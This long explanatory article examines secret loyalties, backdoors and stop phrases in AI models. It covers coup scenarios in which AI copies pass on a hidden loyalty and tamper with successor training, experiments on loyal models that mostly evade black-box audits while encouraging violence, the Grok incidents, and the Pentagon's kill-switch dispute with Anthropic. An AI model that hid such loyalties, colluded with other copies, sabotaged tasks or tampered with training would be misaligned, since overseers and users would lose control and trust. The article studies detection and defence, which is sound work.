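| Unlocks a hidden ability | Keeping a dangerous skill from thieves | Keep the strongest version for themselves | Computing power, and evaluators who don't notice |
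| Removes refusals | Letting testers study the model | Have the model do illegal work, such as planting a loyalty | A way around logs and monitors |
| Makes the model serve the holder | None | Direct the model against the people who use it | Wide use of the model in government or the army |

A general or contractor who already sends messages on a military network could get the phrase to the machines much more easily than a company outside it could. A stop key is therefore most dangerous if the person holding it also has influence inside the customer's organisation.

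Forethought recommends a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons as a defence against coups. Humans would control the switch, and it would be hard-coded so that it didn't depend on what a neural network had learned. This recommendation supports having an emergency stop, but not hiding one in a model's weights. Even a disclosed off-switch would be dangerous if one person controlled it. But an army that knows about the switch can require several people to approve its use, and can keep some forces that the switch can't disable.

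### Passing a loyalty to the next model

A developer that trains a new model from scratch starts with new weights, so a backdoor in the old model doesn't carry over by itself. Someone has to add the stop phrase to each new model's training. A secretly loyal model that helped build its successor could add the phrase for its principal.

Forethought illustrates this risk with a fictional US government project in 2030. Its director, Nathan Reeves, replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every future system secretly loyal to him too. Each generation builds the loyalty into the next. Outside testers can't detect the loyalty because their tools are much less advanced, and the military receives drones and tanks that serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

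The password version could spread among models that are already running. Forethought's 2026 note describes a scenario in which an insider puts the password into the company's shared code or a system prompt. Every copy of the model that reads it starts pursuing the hidden goal and passes the password on to other copies. Once most copies have read it, they tamper with the training of the next model so that it is loyal all the time, not only after reading the password.

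AI systems are already in a position to attempt the tampering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's monitors flag one or two of every thousand records of agent activity, or about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of those, which is roughly one in a million of all records. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about models that develop bad goals by accident and pass them on, but models could pass on a planted loyalty the same way. People still set the broad direction of research and decide which models to release.

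Each handover could also fail. If a loyalty had an independent 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving five would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If the chance is 70% each time, the figure falls to 17%. A principal who still ran the company could plant the loyalty again after a failure. But every attempt would create more evidence, and an auditor would need to find evidence of only one attempt.

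### How likely is a secret takeover?

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, a number he called "very made up". To reach it, he roughly supposed a 40% chance that an executive would decide to attempt a coup and a 40% chance that the plan would then work. Multiplying these gives 16%, and he added that the total might be higher because a head of state could also attempt a coup. The estimate covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, so the chance of one that depends on a hidden key must be lower.

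One reason for doubt is that many people would have to keep quiet. A company can't tell its whole staff that it is planning a coup and expect nobody to talk. If each person who knew had an independent 10% chance of revealing the secret within a year, it would stay secret for the year with a probability of

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

among 50 people, but 59% among five. Forethought expects automation to reduce the number who need to know, perhaps to one. Planting a simple trigger already takes little work, as the Backdoor4Good experiments showed. Davidson thinks the plotters would ideally include both the staff who shape the model's behaviour and those who test it, though access to the testers' code might be enough.

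This objection is weaker for a backdoor that began as a safety measure. The staff who planted it would think they had acted responsibly, and keeping the phrase secret would be part of their job. They would have no reason to report anything until somebody misused the backdoor.

A company that planted a secret loyalty in a model would also risk discovery, even years later, through new tests on stored weights, records of the training data, or employees with better tools than outsiders have. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that secretly making a prominent model loyal would then have been very difficult. A year later, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) described small-scale loyalties that mostly escaped black-box audits, but hiding one from a large company's own staff is much harder. A developer caught with a stop phrase would also have an innocent explanation, unlike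 one caught with a model loyal to its chief executive.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that researchers have neglected the problem. Kwon and nine others, including Davidson, presented it online in May. They call a loyalty secret if the model's operators, auditors and users don't know about it. They argue that regulation, market pressure and public criticism may be able to deal with an open loyalty, but a secret one is designed to escape all three, so detecting it requires technical work.

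Their case that the threat is "addressable" rests partly on the fact that every loyalty has a principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* explains why this helps. An auditor looking for accidental bad goals has to consider almost anything, but only a fairly short list of people are able to plant a loyalty and likely to want one. The auditor can check whether the model treats any of them unusually well. This is a good reason for optimism about loyalties to named people. The check helps much less with a developer-held key, because the model may obey whoever types the phrase and favor no one in particular.

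A key of that kind is also easier to steal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a loyal model must be able to recognise its principal, and that defenders could exploit this by impersonating the principal. A rival plotter could do the same. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the Forethought report, feared that hackers might impersonate a trusted person and take over the systems. The intruders who replaced Juniper's constant similarly took over an existing control.

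Competition between AI companies offers some protection. Davidson told AXRP that two companies' models could check each other for secret loyalties, since a backdoor in one would be no reason to expect one in the other. An army might let one company's model control a robot and let the other's shut it down. This would work less well if one company got far ahead, or if the plotters could tamper with the checking model too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. Davidson also expects hundreds of specialised systems to control an army's weapons, and doubts that a company could easily make all of them obey it.

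A plotter might also hesitate to trust the model. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that an executive who had taught a model to hide its loyalty should worry that it was hiding a different loyalty from the executive. Davidson replied that the company might have private tests that the model had never learned to pass. The worry could still deter a cautious executive from handing an army to a secretly loyal model, but it would do little to deter someone with a stop phrase, who only has to trust that the model will stop.

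Some measures meant to prevent coups could also concentrate power. Another reader of *AI-enabled coups* warned that leaders who took the threat seriously might put their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who seized power would be on their side. A leader could justify taking control of a stop key with the same reasoning.

### Open control and the Grok incidents

A head of state may not need a backdoor. Davidson told AXRP that a powerful leader could simply declare it proper for government AI to be loyal to them, avoiding the technical difficulty and the risk of discovery. A company's owner can also influence a model openly, by appointing the people who train it, setting the rules for its behaviour and approving its instructions. Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how much influence is possible without a backdoor.

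On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One such answer went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). People noticed within hours because the replies were public and obviously out of place.

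xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised more checks but didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

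This incident shows that someone inside a leading company could change what a widely used chatbot told the public without going through review. It was not a backdoor in the strict sense, because the new instruction was in the prompt rather than the weights, needed no trigger, and affected so many conversations that people noticed it. An instruction that applied only when a rare phrase appeared might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

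In July, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches as it worked, and some were for Musk's posts. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

This looks more like a loyalty, since the model gave one person's views special weight and nobody had told users that it would. However, there is no public evidence that anyone planted it, and Musk had no secret phrase to trigger it. The questions themselves triggered it for any user. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats it as a possible accidental loyalty, which a model might develop if its training tended to reward agreeing with its owner. If such accidents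 turn out to be common, a company caught with a deliberate loyalty could more plausibly claim that it was accidental.

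## Auditing models trained to favour one politician

Users could see Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, but a model with a planted loyalty might give no such sign. Alfie Lamerton, who runs a small group called Formation Research, and Fabien Roger built such models to see whether auditors could find the loyalty. They reported the results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* in May 2026.

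The models were versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly released Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each was trained to favour one real politician, whom the paper calls A. If a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. It refused similar requests from extremists who supported someone else, and gave A's peaceful supporters ordinary advice.

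The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met the conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about politician A without the extreme intent, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

In ordinary use the trained models were almost the same as the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference at each point in an answer as

KL = Σ p(v) ln[p(v) ÷ q(v)],

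where p(v) is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next fragment v, and q(v) is the trained model's probability. The result is zero if the two agree exactly, and it averaged 0.0043 for the model with 7 billion weights. An auditor with copies of both models would then need about

ln 100 ÷ 0.0043 ≈ 1,070

fragments of text, or nearly two pages, to say with odds of 100 to 1 which model had written it. Most customers don't have the original to compare, and the difference would show only that somebody had retrained the model.

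### What the auditors knew and what they found

The auditors used three kinds of black-box audit:

- **Questioning.** They asked the model about its loyalty, or started a conversation and let the model write both sides, so that it interrogated itself.
- **Prefilling.** They wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. Some versions used a pretend private notepad, and others left out the chat format, in case the model kept its secret only while playing the assistant.
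- **Automated auditing.** Anthropic's Petri, an AI auditor, played different users in long conversations and scored the model's behaviour.

Lamerton and Roger repeated the audits with five levels of knowledge. The table shows how often questioning and prefilling revealed the loyalty. Each figure is based on 150 answers, and a person checked every answer that an AI judge had flagged.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Clean originals |
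|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. As 2, and when this loyalty activates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. As 2, and whom it serves | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5. Both when it activates and whom it serves | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

When the auditors knew the principal, the number of successes rose from none in 450 answers to 21. Knowing only when the loyalty activated did not help. Direct questions produced 11 of the 21 successes, although they had never worked in Lamerton and Roger's earlier post, which used a third as many answers. The auditors wrote only ten prompts for each technique, so a more inventive team might do better.

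The models may not have been lying when they denied having a loyalty. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models are poor at describing behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions.

A success rate of 4.7% is less hopeless than it sounds, because an auditor can keep asking. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

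1 − 0.953⁵⁰ ≈ 91%.

Recognising a genuine confession is harder, because models under this sort of pressure often invent secret loyalties. Although the AI judge knew exactly which loyalty to look for, only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged across all the models were genuine. An auditor who didn't know the loyalty would have to investigate every invented confession.

Petri did no better at the first four levels, where its scores for the trained models were close to those for the clean ones. At the fifth, it played angry supporters of A, and the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each trained model. However, the clean model with 1.5 billion weights, which had no loyalty to A, gave similar answers in 70% of its conversations because it was willing to help extremists.

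Swapping the politician's name helps auditors distinguish loyalty to one politician from general carelessness. In Petri's audits of the 7-billion-weight model, three of the four scores were clearly higher for A than for four other politicians. Questioning and prefilling also had a higher detection rate for A, at 18%, than for the others, at 4% to 8%.

An auditor who doesn't know the principal could run this test on a list of suspects. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) estimates that about 25 people deserve high priority, or up to 2,000 if the list includes every insider able to tamper with training. If the auditor also had 40 possible activation conditions to try, and held 20 conversations for each combination, 25 suspects would require

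25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000

conversations. A large company could afford that, but 2,000 suspects would require 1.6 million. The test also assumes that the auditor's list includes the right condition.

Audits can work well on models that don't hide what they are doing. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the company's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage it openly. A person working with an automated auditor caught all three of these models and didn't wrongly flag either of two harmless ones.

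The loyal models were also unreliable, which makes the low detection rates harder to interpret. Even when Petri was given both facts, it brought out the loyalty less often than Lamerton and Roger's own test conversations did. A backdoor that often fails in realistic conversations is harder to find, but also less useful to its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make one that works more consistently.

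### Reading the training data

Searching the training data worked much better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on ordinary conversations mixed with a small share of poisoned examples, which taught the loyalty. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random transcripts from each mixture on a scale of 1 to 5 for how worrying each was.

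| Poisoned share of the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Poisoned transcripts expected among the 100 | How often the loyalty worked in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 12.5 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 6.25 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 3.1 | 55.5% |

Haiku did not obviously get worse at spotting poisoned transcripts as they became rarer. In each sample, it gave its top score to two clean transcripts and to between a third and a half of the poisoned ones expected in a random sample. These rates are very rough because Haiku caught only one to five poisoned transcripts per sample. But a reviewer would need to read only a few flagged transcripts to find one in which the assistant helps to plan political violence, and Lamerton and Roger argue in an earlier post that such an example has no innocent explanation.

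By comparison, black-box audits of these three models found the loyalty in fewer than 1% of answers even when the auditors knew the principal.

A real attacker would probably poison a much smaller share of the transcripts. Suppose a million transcripts include 250 poisoned ones, and the inspector flags 40% of those and 2% of the clean ones. It would flag 100 poisoned transcripts and about 20,000 clean ones, so reviewers would read about 200 flagged transcripts for each poisoned one they found. That is tedious but feasible, since a single discovery could start an investigation. The experiment does not show whether so few examples could plant a loyalty, because Lamerton and Roger reduced the poisoned share by adding clean data and kept the amount of training on poisoned examples roughly constant.

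The method would be much less effective against an emergency stop phrase. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model to declare its love for A whenever it read one odd sentence. This trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. A stop phrase would therefore leave far less evidence in the data, and each example would look like an ordinary refusal after some strange words. Auditors might still detect a stop phrase if the training was rushed, because at one point in training the fixed-trigger model declared its love for A in response to 21% of inputs that did not contain the trigger.

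Developers can teach a model a loyalty without using suspicious training examples. In research on "subliminal learning", a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists came to prefer owls. An inspector reading the numbers would find nothing about owls. Lamerton and Roger accept that methods like this could defeat their inspection entirely.

How useful inspection is also depends on who controls the data. It could protect a company from one dishonest employee if other staff check everything that goes into training. It offers customers little protection from the company itself, which rarely shows them the data and could remove the poisoned part before doing so. An outsider could rely on an inspection only with proof that the files were complete and that the company had trained the released model on them.

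### How a loyalty differs from a fixed trigger

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* compares hidden behaviours on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of situations that trigger the behaviour, from one exact phrase to any situation the model judges suitable. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed response to whatever it judges would help its principal.

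| Hidden behaviour | When it activates | How freely the model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop phrase | Only when the phrase appears | Not at all, because it always refuses or stops |
| Password lock | Only when the password appears | Very little, because the user decides what to do with the unlocked ability |
| Loyalty to A in the experiment | In many different conversations, if an extremist wants to help A | A little, because it writes its own advice but always gives the same kind of help |
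| Full secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees a good opportunity | Almost completely, including whether to wait |

A behaviour can be narrow on one scale and broad on the other, as when a specific password makes a model pursue a broad hidden goal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats behaviours at the broad end of either scale as the most concerning, and researchers have barely begun to study them.

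The scales describe the model's freedom, not the key holder's power. For example, a stop phrase is at the narrow end of both scales, but it could still help a coup succeed.

Broad activation gives auditors more chances to see the behaviour. If a loyalty affected one ordinary conversation in a thousand, an auditor who held 3,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of encountering it. Those conversations would almost certainly not contain a secret phrase made of random words. But a model that decides when to act on its loyalty might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test, whereas a simple stop phrase works the same way in a test as anywhere else. The experiment with A is weak evidence about such a model, because the model tested had a narrow loyalty and mostly fixed actions.

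### Tests with more access

Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box audits might succeed where theirs failed. An early attempt, 2vane's *LoyalLens*, came out of a July 2026 research contest on secret loyalties. 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that differed by only about 120 word fragments, so that one model in each pair favoured an invented principal and the other did not. A probe of the models' internal activity told the two apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal.

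That score overstates how useful the probe would be to an outside auditor, because it needs the matching clean model, which an outside auditor would rarely have. A probe built for one principal also failed on another. The project also found that the models favoured their principal largely regardless of how much the principal stood to gain, so they had learned a bias and showed little sign of pursuing a goal.

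*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes another contestant's audit of a 7-billion-parameter model supplied by the organisers. Direct questions again revealed nothing. When the contestant described the same business dispute with different company names, the model recommended tough scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The post doesn't give the number of trials, so this is only a hint that swapping names can also detect broader loyalties.

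A more careful study needs only the suspect model's answers. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a model a secret instruction to want to harm the user but to act helpfully because it had no opportunity. Amram then removed any answer that looked harmful. A second model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant, scored each remaining answer x:

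score = log P(x, if the assistant secretly wants to harm the user) − log P(x, if it is an ordinary assistant).

A positive score means the answer is more likely to have come from the harmful assistant. After adding up the scores of 30 answers, the method ranked the secretly harmful model above the ordinary one 94% of the time. GPT-4.1, judging the same answers, reached 48%, about the same as guessing.

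If this works on loyalties that come from training, an always-active loyalty could leave traces in answers that look innocent. The method would probably miss the loyalty to A, which had almost no effect on ordinary conversations. It also works only if the auditor already suspects a particular intention and can describe it.

White-box methods, which use a model's internals, have not always helped auditors. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models did not disclose when asked, including secret loyalties to countries or blocs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that white-box methods gave an automated auditor no advantage in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), prefilling and similar black-box methods worked best in two of three settings, and white-box methods in the third.

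The evidence so far suggests that someone with an ordinary account is unlikely to find a narrow loyalty in a small model unless they already suspect the right person. The outlook for detection would improve if a white-box audit found the loyalty without a clean copy of the model or the principal's name, and without falsely flagging models that have no such loyalty. The contest's organisers have released material for such a test. In *sl-organism-c-7b*, Alamerton asks researchers to work out whether a model has any secret loyalty, without telling them the answer.

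How broad a loyalty researchers can build is still an open question, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research placement supervised by the two. If a broad loyalty needs even more training data than the loyalty to A did, a company that checks its data carefully has a good chance of catching it. But if a few hundred harmless-looking examples are enough, the best defence in this experiment would no longer work.

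## The Pentagon's fear of a kill switch in Claude

Lamerton and Roger planted a hidden loyalty to see whether auditors could find it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accused Anthropic of being able to do something similar. It warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and barred it from the department's supply chain. Nobody has shown that Claude contains a hidden trigger. Two courts had to consider how much control Anthropic keeps over a model after handing it over, and they reached different results under different laws.

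### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a relationship that went well at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, began using a special version called Claude Gov in March 2025, and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million that July.

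Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the military was using the model.

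In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

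Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

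Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do business with the company. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this wider ban. Anthropic received the formal designation, dated 3 March, the following day, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

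### The Michael memo

The government's written case is a four-page memo that Michael approved on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced his decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He said the Pentagon would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also raised the risk of drift, in which a model gets worse as its maker introduces new data.

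Part of the distrust came from a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

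Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If he remembered this correctly, it is a more serious complaint than the first, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. However, it concerns permission under a contract, and an officer who ignored the contract would still have a working model.

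The government's conduct makes it harder to believe that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

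### The facts that neither side disputed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in Washington, D.C., and the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in California (Anthropic, 2026). In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

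Lin found that several facts about the technology were undisputed. Once Anthropic has given the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what the military types. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the scoring system can't interfere with the model.

A delivered model's weights also stay fixed, so it can't drift. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new version and supply it as a complete replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before the Pentagon approves it. They use prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.

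Most of this evidence came from declarations by two Anthropic executives. It is "undisputed" in the sense that the government had every reason to challenge it but offered nothing to contradict it. The government itself relied on one of the declarations when it described the testing. However, "undisputed" does not mean that an independent expert had inspected the systems.

The government changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his next declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that the department feared Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", which they called model poisoning. They said real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

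Lin treated this shift as evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In her view, the statute is about covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

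The later argument may well have been a pretext, but it was technically much better than the first. Michael's memo had mixed up two kinds of control, only one of which needs a connection to the customer's machines.

### A remote switch and a trigger planted before delivery

Anthropic can't send a shutdown command to the Pentagon's copy of Claude if it can't reach that copy. But a trigger trained into the model before delivery wouldn't require that access, because it would already be in the weights the Pentagon receives. If the model is then left unchanged, no later training can remove the trigger.

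| Form of control | What the supplier needs after delivery | The evidence about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | A connection to the running model | It has no connection |
| A harmful change in a new version | The customer has to install the version | The Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it |
| A secret phrase in the delivered weights | The phrase has to appear in something the model reads | Nobody has shown that one exists |
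| A hidden response to certain kinds of task | Nothing | Nobody has shown that one exists |
| A limit in the contract | The customer has to comply, or a court has to enforce the limit | It had two limits and disclosed both |

Anthropic would find it hard to use a secret phrase against the Pentagon. It can't type the phrase into a classified network, and it can't see the prompts, so it wouldn't know whether the model had received it. However, a model that analyses foreign intelligence reads a lot of text written by outsiders, so the phrase might reach it through a public web page or an intercepted email. A foreign government that had stolen the phrase from Anthropic might plant it in the same way. That would be a better reason for the Pentagon to worry than Anthropic's opinions about surveillance.

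A trigger that responds to a situation would fit the government's theory better, because nobody would have to send the model a signal. A supplier could train a model to do slightly worse work whenever a task looked like mass surveillance of Americans. The supplier would then be enforcing its limit without knowing what the customer was doing, and the customer might blame the poor results on the technology. Researchers have trained small models to behave in roughly this way, so the idea isn't far-fetched.

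There is no evidence that Anthropic planted a trigger in Claude, and the government didn't claim to have found one. Michael had described an audit to look for malicious or unintended intrusions in the Anthropic technology already in use, but the government didn't claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Lin saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A rival that had accepted "all lawful uses" could plant a trigger just as easily.

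### What testing before use could establish

Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's testing. The government introduced no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability, so she had no reason to assume they would. That was a sensible way to decide a lawsuit, but whether the tests would find a planted trigger depends on the kind of trigger.

Audits that examine only a model's answers, as the Pentagon's tests do, would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. The testers are much more likely to set off one triggered by a kind of task, because they already use prompts based on the military's intended work, but they would still have to recognise the hidden behaviour. Outright refusals are easy to notice, as when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic worked with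 the government and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice.

Slightly worse work is harder to spot. Suppose that an honest model would get 80% of a certain type of task right and a sabotaged one gets 70%. A standard formula gives the number of tasks that each model must attempt for the testers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm:

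(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290.

The first bracket depends on how sure the testers want to be, and the second on how much the scores vary by chance. The Pentagon can easily run 290 tasks, but it has no honest copy of the same model for comparison. It can use an earlier version of Claude, a rival's model or human experts, but if the new version scores lower than they do, it might just be worse at the task.

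The testers could learn more from the weights. Whoever hosts Claude for the military must have a copy and could in principle run a scanner like Microsoft's on it, although the supplier could have tried the same scanner first. Lin's order describes tests of behaviour and doesn't mention a search of the weights.

The Pentagon's tests are decent evidence that Claude does the work the military wants in the conditions the military has thought of, but weak evidence that no rare phrase would trigger a backdoor. Because the same is true of every model the Pentagon buys, this is a reason to demand better inspection from all suppliers and a poor reason to single out one of them.

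### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. case went worse for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the supply of AI during a war.

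At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic repeated that it couldn't control its models once they were running in classified settings. Two of the three judges doubted that this was enough. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the third, Judge Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

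The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The decision depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly than the law at issue in the California case. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

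The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully, and read "deny" as declining to allow something, so a supplier can be a risk without having a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

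Anthropic had told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the best argument in the ruling, because a military that refused updates to avoid unwanted changes would be using a much weaker system than its rivals within a year or two. It has to keep accepting new versions, and the supplier decides what goes into them.

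But this argument applies to every AI company, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, because they all shape their models through training. The majority didn't need to find a hidden trigger, or to explain why the Pentagon's tests of each new version would fail. Anthropic differed from the other companies because it had openly refused a contract term.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
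|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The rulings conflict less on the definition than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The courts do disagree about the government's reasons, since Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against a critic, while the appeals court majority found no causal link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety.

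In her dissent, Henderson would read "manipulate" as describing a hostile act, because it appears in the definition alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

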